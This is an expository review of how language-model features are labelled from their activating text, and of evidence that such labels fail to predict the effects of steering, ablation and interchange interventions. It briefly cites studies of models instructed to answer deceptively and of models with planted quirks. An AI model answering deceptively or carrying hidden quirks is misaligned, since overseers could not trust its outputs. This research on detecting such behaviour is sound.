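# Evidence that activation-based feature labels fail to predict causal effects

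## How features are labelled and how a label can be tested

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary words, of what one unit inside a language model represents, such as "legal representation" or "browser developer tools". Large models contain millions of these units, too many for people to label, so researchers have other language models write the labels. Researchers usually give the labelling model only passages of text on which the unit is strongly active. People also use the labels to change a model's behaviour. They look up a unit by its label, turn it up or switch it off, and expect the output to change as the label suggests. A growing number of experiments test whether it does.

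### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model is a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result on to later layers. A neuron is one entry in that list, taken just after the layer applies a simple nonlinear function.

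Most neurons are inconvenient units of explanation because they don't each stand for one thing. A single neuron may be active on several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has activation dimensions, so several concepts have to share the same neurons.

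Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small network that they train on the activations of one layer. Write $h(x)$ for the activation vector at a token position $x$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns this vector into a much longer list of feature activations,

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(h(x)-b_d)+b_i\big),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from that list,

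$$\hat h(x)=b_d+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ determine when feature $i$ switches on. When it is on, the feature adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the vector, and $b_d$ is a constant offset. Training favours a close reconstruction that uses few active features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical size of an SAE, with usually fewer than 1% active on a given input. Researchers hope this sparsity pushes each feature towards a single concept.

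A "feature" here is either a single neuron or a single SAE direction. A neuron also has a direction $d_i$, its output weights. Every feature therefore has one set of numbers that determines when it fires and another that determines what it adds to the model's computation, and a description can be about either.

### From activating text to a label

The standard way to label a feature starts by looking at when it fires. This method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

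To label features, researchers run the model over a large collection of text and record how strongly each feature activates on each token. For each feature, they then select the passages with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. The OpenAI project used the top 20 out of 50,000 texts, according to Atkinson and Feucht's seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). A second language model, the explainer, receives these passages with their activation values and writes a phrase or sentence describing what they have in common. This description is the feature's activation-based label, and the last step is to score it.

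*Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), from the open-source research group EleutherAI, gives a simple example in which the marked words in three passages are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". An explainer shown these should answer with something like "English idioms". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its argument with a less simple example, a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. An explainer that saw only those sentences would presumably label it "competition in business and finance", and nobody reading the same sentences would object.

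The label depends on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens per feature and varied how they chose the passages. Labels based only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were concise and specific but failed on passages where it fired weakly. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much. The label also depends on the corpus the passages come from. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving the explainer no activating passages on which to base a label.

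The method is cheap, at about $200 per million labels in the set-up of Paulo and colleagues, and has become widespread as a result. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that most evaluations of how interpretable SAEs are now rely on one language model to label features and another to score the labels. Much of this work uses EleutherAI's software library delphi or SAEBench, a suite of SAE benchmarks. The largest public source of labels is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can search more than 50 million features by the meaning of their labels.

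Neuronpedia's main labelling method followed the OpenAI recipe until June 2025, when Lin (2025) announced a replacement in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. The replacement also shows the explainer the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that come right after its top activations. It changed one feature's label from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because every token following the feature's top activations was an 8. A more recent Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, also includes the ten most promoted tokens. It has supplied labels for SAE-like components of Gemma 3 27B from the release that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*.

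Labels of the older kind are still widely used. *SAEExplainer* (2026) treats Neuronpedia's labels in the OpenAI tradition as the state-of-the-art baseline and uses the site's default labels as training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses labels from the site to examine models with planted quirks. It uses a language model to classify each active feature's label as related or unrelated to the quirk. Errors in the labels directly affect the findings of such a study.

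### Scores for a label

Three scores dominate the literature. The oldest is simulation. A language model that sees only the label goes through a text and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. With $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, the simulation score is their Pearson correlation,

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

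which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the truth and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Just over 1,000 of OpenAI's neuron labels reached 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and the project's own write-up says so.

Simulation is slow, and EleutherAI had a further complaint. Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, yet a simulator that marks every "stop" can still earn a high correlation. EleutherAI therefore proposed two yes-or-no tasks. In detection, a scoring model reads the label and a set of whole passages and picks out those on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the passages come with some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. Researchers often report both as balanced accuracy,

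$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12\big(\Pr[\text{yes}\mid\text{correct item}]+\Pr[\text{no}\mid\text{incorrect item}]\big),$$

so that guessing earns 0.5. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost for 100,000 features, with a mid-sized open model as scorer, at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

All three scores measure whether a label predicts when the feature fires, and none uses the model's output. Paulo and colleagues call them correlational for this reason. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its labels treat a neuron as a function of the input text and leave out its downstream effects. Its write-up gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Such a neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. Popular accounts also describe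 features by what activates them and leave out their effects. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, which introduces the company's free collection of SAEs, describes a feature as essentially a detector that lights up when the AI recognises a concept.

The scores are rough even as measures of firing. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. The site crops its passages around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of them. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and if the marks in the incorrect items were placed at random, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880. On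 text without the cue, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the true labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels do carry information about firing.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how stable the scores are by rescoring the same features with different text collections, samples, explainers and wordings. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the design of the SAE did. On simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features under one random sample of passages overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. A published score for a single feature therefore deserves little weight. A label that fails to predict a feature's effects may also have described its inputs poorly, so studies of that failure need to check how well the label describes the inputs.

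Gur-Arieh and colleagues do so with an input test, a check of whether a description predicts which texts activate the feature. A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that ought to activate the feature and five that ought not to. The researchers run both sets through the model, take the highest activation in each sentence, and average within each set. The description passes if

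$$\bar m_{\text{activating}}>\bar m_{\text{neutral}} .$$

Any positive difference is enough. That makes the test lenient, and the paper acknowledges that a binary threshold may oversimplify how a feature behaves.

### Changing a feature while the model runs

To find out what a feature does, researchers alter it during a run and compare the output with that of an untouched run. The three interventions that matter most here all overwrite the feature's activation with some other value $c$, which changes the activation vector to

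$$h'(x)=h(x)+\big(c-f_i(x)\big)\,d_i .$$

They differ in where $c$ comes from.

In steering, researchers set $c=m$, where $m$ is a chosen and usually high value, and often hold it fixed at every token position. A common variant adds a multiple of the direction instead of overwriting, $h'(x)=h(x)+\alpha d_i$. Steering the business feature means forcing it on while the model continues a prompt unrelated to business. The chosen value may be well outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text.

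Ablation removes the feature by setting $c$ to zero or to the feature's average activation, $\mu_i$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, list it among the ways to measure how much a component matters to a model. One reason to use the average is that a neuron, unlike an SAE feature, which is normally zero, may rarely be at zero. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on text where it is already inactive, so Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, remove an SAE feature only in contexts where it is active. They record how this changes the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

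An interchange intervention takes the value from a second text $x'$, so that $c=f_i(x')$. For example, the model might process "The two supermarkets are locked in a price", where the business feature is active, with that feature set to the value it had on a sentence about gardening. The intervention replaces only this value. The feature actually takes the replacement value on some input, which is an advantage over clamping it to an arbitrary number. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept from the stronger claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept in the input affects the model's later behaviour through that neuron. Interchange interventions suit the stronger claim.

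The logit lens involves no run of the model at all. It multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix $W_U$, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into logits:

$$w=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The highest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes directly, the lowest to those it suppresses. The calculation is nearly free, but it leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues class it as correlative for that reason. An explainer that reads such a list of tokens, or a list of the tokens that steering made more likely, writes an output-based description. A combined description draws on the activating passages as well.

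Comparing interventions requires a measure of their size. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, $P$, and with it, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If a model assigns equal probability to two tokens, an intervention that shifts the probabilities to about 81% and 19% produces a divergence of 0.25, using natural logarithms, and one that shifts them to about 90% and 10% produces a divergence of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention as this divergence averaged over a set of prompts.

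Matched intervention strength means scaling each intervention until it reaches the same divergence. Setting two features to the same value is not enough, because one may have a much longer direction than the other or feed into more of the later computation. Very strong interventions also distort the comparison, because they make the model repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and such output is easy to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose their clamping values to produce divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. When they tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, the test results were similar but the text degenerated. For example, clamping a feature labelled with purchasing activities made the model write "purchase" over and over.

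The OpenAI project also proposed a score with an intervention in it, which Atkinson and Feucht set out. Let $p$ be the model's normal output distribution, $p_s$ its output when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations, and $p_\mu$ its output when the neuron's average replaces them. The ablation score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{JSD}(p_s,p)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{JSD}(p_\mu,p)]},$$

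with JSD for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL. It was too expensive for routine use, and the project mostly reported correlations. Although it measures output, the score does not test whether the label describes the output. A simulator that predicted the activations perfectly would make $p_s$ equal to $p$ and earn the full mark of 1, whatever the neuron did to the text and whether or not the label mentioned it.

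### One feature, two tests

An output test checks whether a description predicts how the model's output changes when the feature changes. In one such test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a judge model pick which of three sets of steered texts fits the description. In another, Paulo and colleagues measure how much easier a description is to guess after reading steered text.

The business feature shows how a label can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it as an illustration and report no test scores for it, so the results given here are inferred from their description. On the input side, a language model given the label "competition in business and finance" would write some sentences about takeover bids and falling market shares, and some neutral ones about a topic such as the weather. The feature would fire on the first set, so the label would pass. It should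 also do well on simulation, detection and fuzzing for the same reason.

On the output side, the feature amplifies the concept of war. Steering it while the model continues a neutral opening such as "I think" should make the text drift towards war. A judge who has only the label will look for companies and markets, so the steered text will not match and the label will fail. A description taken from the promoted tokens alone, "war", should do well on the steered text but would probably fail the input test, since sentences about battles and armies do not activate the feature. Combining the input and output evidence gives the reading that the feature promotes war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

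A label can also fail to match a feature's effect in other ways. Hoang and colleagues note that features with clear activation descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects, and that the effect of steering can vary from prompt to prompt or even run opposite to the intended direction. An output test that records only a failure doesn't distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. A better description would help with the business feature but would do little for a feature that barely affects the output.

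Studies need to test many features, because a single well-chosen one cannot show how common the problem is. They need to measure how often a label that correctly predicts a feature's activations also predicts, better than chance, what the model does when someone steers, ablates or swaps that feature. They also need to measure how much a description improves when its writer has also seen how the feature affects the model's output.

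## Why activation patterns do not determine a feature's effects

A feature's activation depends on the text and the layers before the feature, while its effect depends on what later layers do with the direction it adds. Even a complete record of when a feature fires may therefore not be enough to predict what happens when someone changes the feature.

### Information a model encodes and information it uses

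Researchers encountered this problem earlier with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as the tense of a verb. High accuracy shows that the activations encode the property, but not that the model uses this information when it predicts a word.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used three methods to rank the 768 neurons in a layer of M-BERT, a multilingual language model, by their relevance to a grammatical attribute such as tense. They tested each ranking in two ways. First, they measured how well a probe predicted the attribute from the top-ranked neurons alone. Second, they shifted those neurons towards their typical values for, say, the past tense and checked whether the model's output word changed only in tense, as from "sleeps" to "slept".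 The method that generally gave the most accurate probes, which models each neuron's values as a bell curve, did worst in most of the interventions. For English tense in layer 2, shifting 150 of its top-ranked neurons changed only the tense in 26% of words. A much simpler method, which ranks neurons by the difference in their average values between tenses, achieved 38% with 30 neurons.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features show a similar gap between encoding information and affecting the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements as true or false and to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with a truth probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that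 ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker (12.2% against 8.5%) when they ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other.

A neuron's input and output weights can point in different directions, so the text that activates it may not indicate its effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared these directions in 12 models. One neuron in OLMo-7B fires where "review" is already a likely next word and makes it even more likely, so its activating passages are a good guide to its effect. Another often fires strongly on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", but it makes the word "again"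 less likely there, which few people would guess from the passages. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of neurons write clearly along a direction that they also detect, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. The rest write mostly in other directions, although many of those are still somewhat related to what the neurons detect.

The claim that a feature controls X therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that the feature fires on X. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to describe this problem. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. For example, some activations may predict whether a model will refuse a request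 because something encoded in an earlier layer affects both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations might then have no effect on the refusal.

Joshi and colleagues place automatically written labels, even those with good scores, on the lowest rung. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half the claims could be read as going beyond the evidence. They graded each claim by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the count includes loose wording as well as mistaken conclusions.

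### What natural text leaves undetermined

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) state the argument mathematically in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They study the scores researchers use to search for the features behind a behaviour, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's success at a task. Researchers compute these scores from ordinary prompts, then steer or ablate the highest-scoring features.

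Let $H$ be the model's activations at one layer, with all token positions of a prompt after the first joined into one long vector. Let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, here the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Steering adds the same multiple of $d_i$ on every prompt, while the edit for ablation, $-f_i d_i$ at each position, varies with the feature's activation. The first-order effect of the intervention, which Guo and colleagues call its attribution, is

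$$A(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes as each entry of $H$ changes. Multiplying it by the edit gives the change in output that the edit would cause if those rates stayed constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over prompts. Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation developers use in training.

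A toy case shows why ordinary prompts may not reveal this quantity. Suppose the activation vector has only two entries, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ is zero on all natural text. Three models compute their outputs as

$$F_1=2x,\qquad F_2=2x+5y,\qquad F_3=2x-5y.$$

The three models give identical outputs on natural text. If a feature has the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and its activation is the vector's component along that direction, then its activation on natural text is $0.6x$. The feature therefore fires most strongly where $x$ is large, and its top-activating examples are the same in all three models. But steering by one unit raises $x$ by 0.6 and $y$ by 0.8, which changes the output by $2\times0.6=1.2$ in the first model, by $1.2+5\times0.8=5.2$ in the second and by $1.2-5\times0.8=-2.8$ in the third.

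Proposition 1 of the paper generalises the example. Let $V$ be the set of directions that one can build from differences between natural activations, which in the toy case is the $x$-axis. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any natural activation $h_1$, and define a new model

$$F_\zeta(h)=F(h)+\zeta\cdot(h-h_1).$$

The added term is zero on every natural activation, so the two models agree on all natural data, and so does every statistic that researchers compute from those data. The gradients, however, differ by $\zeta$ everywhere. If $\bar u=\mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)]$ is the average edit, the attribution in the new model is

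$$A_\zeta(\Delta)=A(\Delta)+\bar u\cdot\zeta .$$

Whenever $\bar u$ has a component outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can give the attribution any value, positive or negative. The toy models use $\zeta=(0,5)$ and $\zeta=(0,-5)$, which shift the effect by 4 in opposite directions. The effect measured by actually making the edit shifts by the same amount, so the result doesn't depend on using gradients. The construction extends earlier work on image and other classifiers. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any classifier one can build another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

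The proposition applies only if the edit leaves $V$, which depends partly on the amount of data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and no group in their evaluation had more than eleven prompts. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, whereas the activations have at least 768 at each token position. As expected with so few points, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the span. A very large corpus might span the whole space, and natural data could then in principle determine the model's local slopes, but not the effect of steering to values that no text produces.

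The proof also counts $F_\zeta$ as a possible model, but a theory of how language models represent concepts might rule it out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues on such a theory. They show that a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles between vectors can unify two definitions of a concept's direction, one based on probing and the other on steering.

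### Three reasons why a probe mispredicts an effect

A correlation ranks features but doesn't predict how much the output should change. Guo and colleagues predict this with a linear probe, which fits a straight line from the feature's score $s$ to the output across prompts. The score is the component of the final token's activation along the feature's direction. If the line has slope $\beta$ and the intervention changes the score by $k$ on average, the predicted change in the output is $\rho(\Delta)=k\beta$.

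Theorem 1 splits the difference between this prediction and the attribution into exactly three terms. For a probe on a single feature it becomes

$$\rho(\Delta)-A(\Delta)=k(\beta-v\cdot g)+(kv-\bar u)\cdot g-\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H)-\bar u)\cdot(\nabla F(H)-g)\big].$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient, and $v=\mathrm{cov}(H,s)/\mathrm{var}(s)$ is the pattern of activation changes that accompanies a one-unit rise in the score on natural text.

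The Stein residual, $k(\beta-v\cdot g)$, is the error from treating a curved response as a straight line. It is zero if the model's output is a linear function of the activations. For example, if an activation is always $-1$ or $1$, equally often, and the model outputs its cube, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at each point is 3.

The omitted-variable term, $(kv-\bar u)\cdot g$, arises because many things change together in natural text, while an intervention changes only some of them. If two entries of $H$ are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first entry will predict an effect of 1 for an edit to that entry, though the edit has no effect. This term accounts for the whole error in the toy case with three models. On natural text the score is $0.6x$, so a one-unit rise in the score means $x$ has risen by about 1.67.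 The probe therefore predicts a change of 3.33 for all three models, but the true changes are 1.2, 5.2 and $-2.8$, so it is wrong even for the model that ignores $y$. The term also covers edits at token positions that the probe leaves out.

The last term, the average that the formula subtracts, is the edit–gradient covariance. It matters when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity rise and fall together. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so the term is zero, but ablation removes more where the feature is more active. For example, if an activation is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is $x^2/4$, the line through the two points has a slope of ½ and the average edit is $-1$, so the probe predicts a change of $-½$. The attribution is $-1$, because the output is sensitive to the activation only at 2, where there is something to remove. Setting the activation to zero lowers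 the output by ½ on average, as the probe predicts. Attribution describes small edits, so it can mispredict a full ablation when the response is curved, even with a perfect gradient.

### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how important each feature's activation is for predicting the output.

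For the features that FDFI selected, the median attribution under steering was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model, so the probe overstated the effect by a factor of roughly 22 to 36. Guo and colleagues also selected the ten features per task with the steepest slopes. For these, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the effect measured by steering. Selecting for steep slopes favours a large ratio of slope to effect, so 22 to 36 is the fairer estimate for features that researchers would find in other ways. Noise in the slopes does not explain the gap. In 20,000 simulations per model in which the true slope equalled the attribution, the median ratio of attribution to slope was always higher than the observed one. The slope and the attribution had opposite signs in 27 of the 141 FDFI-selected cases where both differed reliably from zero.

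The attribution matched the results of very small steering steps almost exactly. Those steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, so the match mainly confirms that the gradient calculation is correct. When Guo and colleagues steered each FDFI-selected feature by an amount equal to its highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign in about 95 to 98% of cases. At five times that amount, it was wrong by more than half its own size in 65 to 74% of cases. The gradient therefore can't replace direct tests of the strong steering that people often use.

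Ablating single features gave the clearest contrast between the two predictions. Where an ablation had any effect, a gradient calculated for the individual prompt predicted its sign in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. Their probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there, even if the feature is active earlier in the prompt. Probes on scores averaged over all positions rarely predicted zero, but they still overstated the attribution several-fold and disagreed with its sign in 16 to 54% of cases. Using a final-token probe therefore makes activations look worse in the main comparison, but a substantial gap remains without it.

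The gap also affects which features researchers would choose. Across 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues counted how often different scores ranked the feature with the largest steering response first. When they steered in steps of one standard deviation of the feature's score, attribution ranked that feature first in all 28 combinations, the FDFI statistic in four, and the probe's slope in two. Random choice would succeed in about three. With steps of five times the maximum activation, attribution succeeded in only five.

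In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected and ranked 39 features for this task. Ablating the first-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, which means that feature had been suppressing the correct answer, even though this ablation changed the activations only about a quarter as much. The gradient came close to predicting both results. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI on the task, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

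### From numerical scores to worded labels

Guo and colleagues tested correlations, rank tests and probe slopes. None of their experiments involved labels written in words, but their theory also applies to activation-based labels. Replacing the model $F$ with $F_\zeta$ changes neither the passages nor the activations that the explainer receives, so it produces the same label, apart from random variation between runs. Yet steering the feature can have opposite effects in the two models, so a label read as a prediction of what steering will do can't be right for both.

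For labels, the argument doesn't need the condition about $V$. FDFI and the probes use the model's outputs on natural prompts, whereas the explainer is usually given none. The label would therefore stay the same even if every later layer of the model were rewritten in a way that changed its outputs on ordinary text. The argument doesn't apply to labels that use the tokens a feature promotes, because those tokens depend on the model's output matrix.

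The measurements apply less well to labels. A label such as "legal representation" makes no numerical prediction, so it cannot be wrong by a factor of 22 or 36, as a slope can. Guo and colleagues also recorded only the log-probability of one correct answer in short tasks. People who use labels to choose features for steering mostly care about the subject or style of longer text. A feature could reliably turn a story towards its labelled topic while barely affecting the answer to a question about a capital city.

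The theory also does not show that activations are uninformative in practice. Proposition 1 establishes that a model with the same natural behaviour but different effects can exist, but training may seldom produce one that differs so sharply. Several of the studies above found useful information in activations. Antverg and Belinkov found that ranking by the difference in average activation worked best under intervention. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 17.6% of answers with features chosen partly by activation, against 6.1% with features chosen only by alignment with the probe. Even in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the sets of features that FDFI selected did fairly well on new prompts. Ablating sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average advantage was not clearly different from zero after allowing for variation between tasks.

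Evidence from outputs is also incomplete, because it does not reveal when a feature fires. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many directions at a single layer have equivalent effects on behaviour, because small changes along many directions leave the output unchanged. Two features could therefore have the same effect when steered but fire on quite different texts.

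## Tests that swap or remove activations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the GPT-4-written labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons that OpenAI had published that year. Few earlier evaluations of neuron labels had changed the neurons to see how the model's behaviour responded. The results are partly of historical interest, because GPT-2 XL is small by current standards and the labels come from an early version of the method, but the test design and the arguments over what a failure means still apply to newer models and to SAE features.

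### Swapping neuron values in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues first checked how well the labels described the neurons' inputs. They drew 300 labels at random from the best-scoring 0.6%, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing examples of the concept. It also judged whether the label covered the words that activated the neuron in a large body of text. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not fire on days that did not follow "on". Any activation above zero counted as firing, so a faint response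 to an unrelated word lowered a label's score as much as a strong one.

The second test used interchange interventions. To test a neuron labelled "years", for example, the researchers use the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. They run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing that neuron's activation with the recorded value and changing nothing else. If the model now answers 2001, the neuron carried the year, whereas an answer of 2024 means it did not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

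The same procedure works for a set of neurons $S$ whose values the researchers swap all at once. Call the prompt that the model completes the base, $b$, and the prompt that supplies the values the source, $s$. Over a collection $D$ of such pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[M(b;\,S\leftarrow s)=M(s)\big],$$

where $M(s)$ is the model's answer to the source prompt, $M(b;\,S\leftarrow s)$ is its answer to the base prompt after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

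The main experiments swapped groups of neurons, because a layer usually spreads a concept over many of them. Huang and colleagues therefore pooled similar labels, such as "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity", into a single concept. Six concepts covered about 80,000 labels, 27% of the total, and each had two tasks that the model could already do. Four of the concepts give an idea of the range:

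| Concept | Share of all labels | Example prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also | played |
| Places | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |

Each task had 256 pairs of prompts that differed only in the example of the concept. In the first half of the network, the tests swapped activations at the word that expresses the concept, and in the second half, at the last word of the prompt.

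They then ranked the neurons by how likely each was to represent the concept and swapped the activations of the top $K$%, with $K$ running from 1 to 100. One ranking came from the labels and their scores, and another was random. A third did not use the labels and put first the neurons that were highly active on examples of the concept and less active on the other words in the test prompts.

Neurons picked by label did about as well as random ones on every task except numbers, where they did better. Ranking neurons by raw activation did much better than both methods on every task, including numbers. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

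### What the wording lost

The raw activations did so well that the labels' poor result can't be explained by neurons having no effect or by activations being uninformative. The previous section showed that activations on ordinary text cannot guarantee a correct prediction of what an intervention will do, but here they were a good practical guide to which neurons mattered. GPT-4 wrote the labels from activations of the same neurons, but the labels left out most of that information.

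Some of the information needed to predict a swap's effect may have been lost before GPT-4 wrote anything, because a neuron that responds reliably but moderately to years may have top-activating examples about something else. The rest would have been lost in the wording, since a phrase such as "numerical values" leaves out how strongly a neuron responds to numbers compared with other words and whether its response differs between numbers, both of which affect the result of a swap.

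The comparison also favours the activation ranking. Huang and colleagues computed that ranking on the test prompts, whereas the labels describe neurons across text in general. They also did not match the strength of the interventions. A swap can change a neuron's activation a lot if the neuron is highly active on the relevant words, but changes it little if the neuron is barely active there, whatever role it plays elsewhere.

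The last advantage concerns rare concepts. Only 0.3% of labels mention time expressions, so on average even the top 1% of neurons in the label ranking must consist mainly of neurons labelled as something else. The label ranking then resembles a random one almost by construction. This may partly explain why numbers, the most common concept, were the exception. It is a weaker explanation for the result on verbs, which 9% of labels mention. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these labels were poor guides to intervention, but it probably overstates how much was lost by putting activations into words.

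### Objections to the test

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so a short label will miss some of them and a swap will disturb them all. Huang and colleagues, who share this view, inspected 100 labels whose neurons also fired on words outside the labelled concept. In at least six cases the extra words were opposites of the concept. For example, a neuron labelled "small or minor changes" responded about as strongly to "enormous" and "drastic". In most cases the extra words were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own. They conclude that single neurons may be the wrong thing to label.

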